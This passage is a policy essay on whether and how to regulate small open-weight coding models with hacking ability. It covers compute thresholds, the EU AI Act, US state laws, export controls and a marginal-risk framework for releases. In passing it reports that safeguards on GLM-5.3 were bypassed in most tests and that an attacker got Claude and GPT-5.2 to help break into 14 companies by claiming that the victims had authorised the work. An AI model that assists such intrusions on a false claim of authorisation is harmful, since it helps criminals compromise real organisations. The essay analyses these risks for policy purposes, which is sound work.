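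Mixture-of-experts models take much less compute to train. On the same text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would need about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Even GLM-5.2, which has to run on a server, would need only 8.6 × 10^24 for pretraining, because it uses 40 billion weights per token. A threshold of 10^25 could therefore also miss a model that is much better at attacking networks than any model that runs on a gaming card.

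### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU also needs a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so these duties also apply to Alibaba.

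Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for free. Apache 2.0 appears to meet this licence condition, but Alibaba's licence for its 2.4-trillion-weight model probably does not, because it has special terms for large companies.

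None of these basic duties requires a developer to test whether a model can hack. That duty belongs to the systemic-risk tier, which has no open-source exemption. Developers in that tier must test their models against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, though protecting it from theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

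A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Alibaba could make that case for Qwen3.8-27B by pointing to its scores on coding tests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. Single-GPU models trail the frontier by five months to a year, so they would rarely qualify on abilities. They might qualify on impact because they can spread widely, as Qwen3.8-27B has with millions of downloads.

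The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026, a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Models released before 2 August 2025, such as the first Devstral Small, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

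Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The open-source exemption may make such cases harder to pursue, because a foreign developer that qualifies needs no representative in the EU. Staff are also scarce. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while Alibaba alone counts more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen.

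### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Most of those derived models have no provider of their own under the EU's rules. Someone who retrains a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the same model, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the limit for Qwen3-32B is about 12 trillion tokens. Shen and colleagues used 8,000 recorded sessions to specialise that model to a single project. If every session filled a context of 32,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 256 million tokens, about 1/47,000 of the limit. Removing a model's refusals takes even less training.

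If modifiers don't know how much compute the original model used, they can use fixed limits. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these as a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. The lower limit is almost 700 times the compute that the 8,000 sessions would use. Modifiers who exceed the limit have to document only their own changes and new training data.

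A company can also become a provider without retraining the model. If a developer outside the EU explicitly excludes European use and a company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties.

The Commission set the limit high so that developers could build on existing models without a heavy burden. This benefits both a hospital that adapts a model to its own software and someone who publishes a version without safeguards.

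### The state laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A 27B model would have to train on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as events that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and in which an AI contributes in ways such as helping with weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention.

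New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that size is now measured by revenue. Google is large enough, but releasing Gemma 4 31B would trigger the duties for frontier models only if it were a frontier model itself.

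The future of both laws is uncertain because a December 2025 federal order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a modified version of a large model only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, five times as many as the pretraining of the 27B example.

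### Why compute is becoming a worse guide to ability

Some of the strongest closed models now fall below the thresholds too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter on the same page notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

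Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Such improvements let a smaller training run produce the same ability. If efficiency tripled, for instance, the 27B example's 5.8 × 10^24 operations would achieve what used to take 1.7 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the model would still count as below the threshold.

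Distillation improves a model's ability with even less compute. SERA's 25,000 sessions contained at most 800 million tokens, about 0.002% of Qwen3-32B's pretraining text. Even several passes over them would have added very little to the model's training compute, yet its score on SWE-bench Verified roughly doubled. The AI Act's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but a developer who trains on the outputs of someone else's closed model may not know how much that was.

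Reinforcement learning also makes pretraining a less reliable guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The compute laws account for this difference better than a limit on loss would, because they count operations from both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

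Compute thresholds do not count computation spent when someone uses the model. For instance, adding a second model that helped choose each command raised the score of Han and colleagues' 30B model by almost 8 points. Users can add improvements like this years after a regulator classifies the model.

People who agree that the thresholds are outdated disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large American developers, which would still exclude the 27B example. In the EU, experts and governments have urged the Commission to update its threshold of 10^25, which tens of models were expected to pass within months. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the threshold to keep the list of covered models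 short would leave single-GPU models further below it. Lowering it enough to include them would also cover many weaker models.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of a model's abilities after training and outside auditors who work inside the company. Tests could cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. For an open-weight model, the tests would have to happen before release.

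### Chips, cloud accounts, licences and hosting sites

US **export controls** limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the training of powerful models and their military use. Training a small model takes relatively few chips. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 2,000 of them could finish the 27B example in about 12 weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $8 million. A company also needs chips for experiments and for running its models, so the controls can still slow it down.

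Enforcement has also been imperfect. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, but it still released GLM-5.3. Once the weights are public, a user needs only an ordinary gaming card to run or adapt a small model.

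**Customer checks** would identify who rents computers from cloud companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them for foreign customers, along with reports on the training of large models. The rule might reveal a company pretraining a new model on rented chips, but a $450 fine-tuning job would look like thousands of others, and someone who owns a suitable graphics card does not need a cloud account.

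**Licence terms** restrain people who have something to lose in court. Alibaba can expect a large company with lawyers and a public product to respect its terms, but not a criminal using a model at home. Apache 2.0 also contains no ban on harmful uses. If the next version had a stricter licence, people who already have the last one could keep using it under the original terms.

**Rules for hosting sites** could require Hugging Face and its competitors to verify uploaders, record which model each file is derived from and remove versions made for crime. Better records would help honest users judge a download, but removing a model would not delete the copies people already have.

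**Government access before release** is better timed because the developer can still decide not to publish. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Models such as Flint or Inkling 2 Mini are unlikely to count as top models, and Alibaba has no duty to submit Qwen.

Rules about how AI is used have no compute threshold. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit images or child sexual abuse material. From December 2027, a bank that assesses customers' credit with an AI system will have to follow the EU's high-risk rules even if the system runs on a gaming card. Hacking is a crime whatever tools are used. These rules work against organisations that regulators can inspect, but the police have to find a criminal before they can enforce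 them.

### The argument over Chinese models

Many politicians in Washington who worry about Chinese open-weight models want more American ones. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, supports open models because startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, because companies and agencies often cannot send sensitive data to one, and because they are valuable for academic research. According to the plan, open models could also become worldwide standards, so it calls for leading ones "founded on American values". It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

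On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with Chinese equipment from Huawei and ZTE. An earlier committee had warned about it in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

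They also fear that China will use cheap models to create dependence and then change the terms. They cite new licences that require some large customers to negotiate, and the heavy losses that Chinese developers can sustain with state support. Another reason is security. An attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

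The chairs made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that these would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and build up American alternatives. The measures address dependence on Chinese models and hidden behaviour in their weights, but they would not have prevented an attack like the one in South Korea, because federal purchasing rules do not control which models criminals use.

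The companies in the investigation have practical reasons for using Chinese models. DoorDash, a food delivery company, gave the easier parts of its code review to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and the harder parts to an American frontier model. It said this worked better and cost less than its earlier system. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. The chairs accept that price, customisation and good performance attract companies, and conclude that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative competitive on both price and performance.

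At single-GPU size, the choice of models is wider than that conclusion suggests. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first in Nixon and colleagues' study of data preparation, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines also offer models for this hardware. The comparison with Huawei also fits less well at this size. A model on a disconnected laptop cannot send data to its developer, and its owner can replace it by swapping a file, while replacing network equipment means sending engineers to cell towers. Replacing the model would still take weeks or months for a company that has fine-tuned it and tested its products around it.

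A ban would also need to define a Chinese model. SERA-32B comes from an American research institute, but its weights started as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A definition based on the origin of the weights would cover SERA, while one based on the most recent developer would let a supplier avoid the ban by fine-tuning a Chinese model a little and renaming it.

China's government supports open release. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 promotes open-source cooperation as a way to share the benefits of AI, especially with developing countries. The House chairs see the same policy as a strategy for influence. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with lasting ties to Chinese technology. Both motives could be real,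 and Chinese companies also want customers for their larger paid models.

Beijing's support may have limits, since the chairs say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could reduce the supply of new open-weight models and of strong teacher models for distillation.

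## Is releasing such models worth the risk?

One more 27B coding model would probably add little to what attackers can do, because they can already download a similar model or rent a much stronger one. A model clearly better than its predecessors would need closer review. A long series of small improvements could also do harm that no single release would cause.

### Six steps for judging a release

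Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the misuse that an open-weight model adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. They propose six steps for assessing it. Suppose a company wants to publish a new 27B coding model that is somewhat better than Qwen3.8-27B:

1. Identify the threat and the attacker. In this example, a criminal with little skill breaks into small companies through default passwords and unpatched software. A spy agency would need a separate analysis, because it has other tools.
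2. Describe the risk without the new model. The criminal can already run Qwen3.8-27B at home, rent a large open-weight model or deceive a closed one.
3. List the existing defences. Companies install updates, ask for a second proof of identity at login and keep backups. Providers of closed models can also look for attacks and close accounts.
4. Find evidence of what the new model adds. The developer could remove the refusals from both 27B models and have them attack the same test systems.
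5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt. Companies could use the new model to look for their own weaknesses, if they employ anyone who can do that.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that nobody will soon build a scaffold that makes the new model far more capable.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They themselves judged the added risk from open models that find software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no criminals who had used them successfully for this. That evidence is out of date, because attackers have since broken into companies with open-weight models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Defenders did have better access in the case of Mythos Preview, which selected defenders could use months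 before anyone could download a comparable model. It is doubtful, however, that small companies will invest in using such tools.

The framework can also count against release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable added risk of fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without expertise make pictures of a specific person.

### What a new small model adds for an attacker

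A criminal can use a small model offline, without an account and at almost no cost per attempt. Qwen3.8-27B already offers all three advantages, so whether they count as an added risk of a new release depends on whether it is compared with models already available.

| What the criminal could use instead | Cost of an attack with 100 million tokens | What the new 27B model adds | What the criminal gives up |
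|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B at home | about $0.72 | some extra ability | nothing |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, rented | $1.19 | offline use, no account | probably skill in long attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, closed | $85 | the same, plus no refusals or bans and a much lower cost | more skill |

The two service prices come from AISI's simulated network attacks. The figure for a home computer assumes six hours at 600 watts, with electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

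Running a model at home instead of renting one saves an attacker less than 50 cents per attack, so the main benefit is secrecy. That benefit is greatest for attackers who would otherwise use a closed service, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. The attacker who broke into 14 companies with Claude and GPT-5.2 told the models that the victims had authorised the work, and the models seldom objected. Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate security testing without knowing the user's intent.

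Cheap attacks matter most to organisations that were not worth attacking before. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many organisations have spent little on security because they assumed attackers had too little reason to target them. If an attack has a 1% chance of success, an $85 attempt pays only when the victim is worth more than $8,500 to the criminal. If an attempt costs 72 cents, the break-even point falls to $72. But rented DeepSeek had already lowered it to $119, so most of this danger comes from cheap open-weight models in general, including those that need a server.

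### The case for restraint

AISI calls the risk from publishing a highly capable hacking model persistent and irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, add that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. Supporters of release accept that it is permanent. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi complains that proposed safety rules give open-weight models special treatment because nobody can give them a kill switch.

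Safeguards on open-weight models are also weaker in practice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while none worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the attacker in Uren's example had little trouble with an older Claude model. Still, unlike Z.ai, Anthropic can fix such a weakness after release.

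A third argument, which OpenAI's researchers acknowledged when they tested gpt-oss, is that small increases in risk add up over many releases. Suppose the best small model can break into 2% of small companies, and each new release raises that rate by a fifth. The first developer adds 0.4 percentage points and can reasonably call the marginal risk low. After eight such releases the rate is 8.6% (2% × 1.2^8), more than four times as high, even though each developer could have called its own marginal risk low. Kapoor and colleagues do not include this accumulation among the three limits they list for their framework, which are that it does not weigh benefits against risks, misses dangers nobody has thought of, and cannot make companies coordinate.

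Developers could account for how risk accumulates across releases by comparing each new model with those available on one fixed date, as well as with its latest competitor. The fixed comparison would show how far the total risk had risen since that date, but it would exaggerate the effect of the latest release, because attackers would still have the previous model if the developer withheld the new one.

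Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts them. OpenAI eventually signed the industry letter as well, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and regards open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

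### The case for release

The letter's main security argument is that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Stanislav Fort's company AISLE is an example, although it sells the system whose results it reports. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE found 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE's system can run on a customer's own hardware without an internet connection. Fort argues that finding and fixing flaws matters more to defenders than writing attacks, because each repair removes a flaw that an attacker could have used.

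Amodei replies that broad access could just as well help attackers more than defenders. In software, much depends on whether defenders install the patches. A defender with a small model has the source code and permission to test it, but has to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that someone has left unpatched.

Researchers also need weights to examine a model's internal activity and to repeat experiments after the developer retires the model. Some safety studies need a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues add that weights alone are not enough for other work, such as tracing a bias to the training data.

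A model that small firms can adapt and keep protects them against changes in price or access. Saxe warns in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that strict rules on releases also limit what startups and independent researchers can develop for defenders.

Dependence on a few providers became a practical problem in June 2026. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts how the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because complying any other way was too complex. Three weeks earlier, Fort had told security officials at NATO that a single government order could cause defences built on one American company to fail.

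A provider can also restrict security work without telling its customers. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron, gives this as a reason the company tests open-weight models. Hacktron had models look for 15 flaws that the maintainers of a web application had already repaired. Using Hacktron's software, GPT-5.5 found 11, DeepSeek V4 found 8, GLM-5.2 found 7 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 6. Hacktron suspects that Opus's safeguards may have interfered, but it did not establish the cause. All the open-weight models in this test need a server, so the results support releasing large models more than small ones.

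Many supporters also argue that if one developer holds back, others will publish anyway. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to improve security instead. The argument is strong for a 27B model that is only slightly better than its competitors. If a rival would publish an equal model three months later, releasing first gives attackers only three extra months. But those months could matter for a model far ahead of its class, and no developer will hold back if they all rely on this argument.

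Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open-weight models can last, but would wait for the first serious harm to prompt restrictions, because governments react to disasters far more readily than they prepare for them. He also values models that belong to their users rather than to a company. His plan works only if people can tell that an open-weight model caused the harm, and an attack run from a private machine may never be traced to one. A later ban would also leave existing copies in use.

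### What changed Nathan Lambert's mind, and what did not

Nathan Lambert has helped build fully open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In his April 2026 post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a blessing that open models took 6 to 18 months to match closed models' abilities. He also expected cost to limit misuse, since by his rough estimate a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 data-centre GPUs, at $10,000 a day. But he acknowledged that hacking might turn out to be a red line for open release.

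Both safeguards proved weaker than he had hoped. GLM-5.3 came out in August, only four months after Mythos Preview, and each Firefox exploit it produced cost Ament and colleagues about $1,000.

Lambert nevertheless became more confident. In a post that Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates to 6 October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected security incidents to accelerate, but he did not expect a sudden change in the level of risk. As evidence, he pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He said that those who warned of disaster had made a prediction that could be proved wrong.

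Reported break-ins rose during and after Black October. By 25 October, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand were asking in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether they had been wrong. In his answer, published five days later, Lambert still largely stood by the post but was "nervous about it", and noted that he was not a security expert. He admitted that he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He now expected that the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

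Several things did not persuade him. He regarded the Firefox exploit as only one of many steps, because a criminal would still have to get people to visit the prepared web page. He took reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. He gave little weight to a suspected theft from the exchange Binance, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks. He also still objected to the language of some warnings, such as podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

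His revision is reasonable, but Black October is weak evidence about open weights, because the known discoveries came from closed models. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release were weak evidence too, since investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Lambert's prediction is hard to test without an agreed measure of "fine", such as the losses insurers pay for. His argument from cost does not apply to single-GPU models, which anyone with a gaming graphics card can run. The main protection against their misuse is that they are still poor at long attacks.

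### How much time do defenders have to prepare?

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders a window in which to prepare. Suppose an ability reaches single-GPU models *L* months after the frontier, and repairing the flaws that it exposes takes *R* months from the same starting point. Then:

exposure = R − L if R is larger than L, and otherwise zero

The earlier forecast for the security skills of models that run on a gaming card implies a lag of roughly 10 to 24 months. The repair times below are assumptions.

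| Software | R | Exposure if L = 10 | Exposure if L = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 2 months | none | none |
| Hospital equipment whose maker must approve each update | 36 months | 26 months | 12 months |

Repair time is less certain than the lag. Several groups have measured the lag, at least for large models, and their estimates differ by months. Repair can take a few days, or never happen if the manufacturer has gone out of business. In May 2026 an article in Lawfare still described it as an open question whether software makers were fixing the flaws that AI finds. The article also expressed doubt that restricting a new model to approved organisations for 90 days would achieve much. That would be enough time for repairs in the table's browser example but not in its hospital example.

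A single value of *R* also hides differences between machines. If repairs reach half of the still-vulnerable machines every three months, 10% remain vulnerable after ten months. If repairs reach half every year, 56% remain vulnerable after the same period. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, found more than 10,000 flaws. If defenders had repaired 90% of them before comparable open models arrived, about 1,000 would have remained.

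The calculation is too optimistic about browsers because it ignores the patch gap. GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack, so users are exposed from the day the fix becomes visible until they install it, however long the lag was.

The hospital would be exposed before a small model arrived, because criminals can rent large open-weight models, which Lee and Barry put six to seven months behind on security skills. With a lag of six months, the hospital would be exposed for 30 months. A single-GPU model would arrive 4 to 18 months into that period and also expose it to attackers who want to work offline or without an account.

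### Options between full release and none

A staged release, like Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, also gives defenders time. Each month of delay adds a month to *L*, as long as no competitor publishes an equal model first. A three-month delay would shorten the hospital's exposure from 26 months to 23 in the less favourable case. The developer can also cancel the release during the delay.

Giving defenders early access makes better use of a delay. This worked for Mythos Preview because the model was stronger than anything else available. Defenders who already use frontier models would learn little from a new 27B model, so its developer should first invite people who cannot get or afford access to frontier models, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software. Someone still has to choose the participants, and the Stimson Center warns that access restrictions can be used as political leverage.

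A developer could release a version trained without attack material. Moonshot's attempt at this filtering prevented only about a sixth of the rise in its model's hacking score. Filtering also makes a model less useful to defenders, who can use working exploits to confirm suspected flaws. A developer could publish the filtered weights and offer the full version to vetted defenders through its own service, but those defenders would then depend on a provider again.

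Of these options, only release conditional on tests sets in advance what would stop publication. For a 27B model, the testers should fine-tune the model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, but give it a better scaffold than OpenAI used. They should then compare it with both current small models and those available at a fixed earlier date.

Anthropic wants such tests to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says they would be effective only if China took part. It also points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models. The exemption would probably cover most single-GPU models, so testing them would be voluntary. Lambert's April essay comes close to Anthropic's position, calling for monitoring specific abilities of open-weight models and, if necessary, trying to regulate them. The signatories of the industry letter also accept testing,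 but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A test before release can show only what a model is able to do, not that it has caused harm, so the signatories might release a model that Anthropic would hold back.
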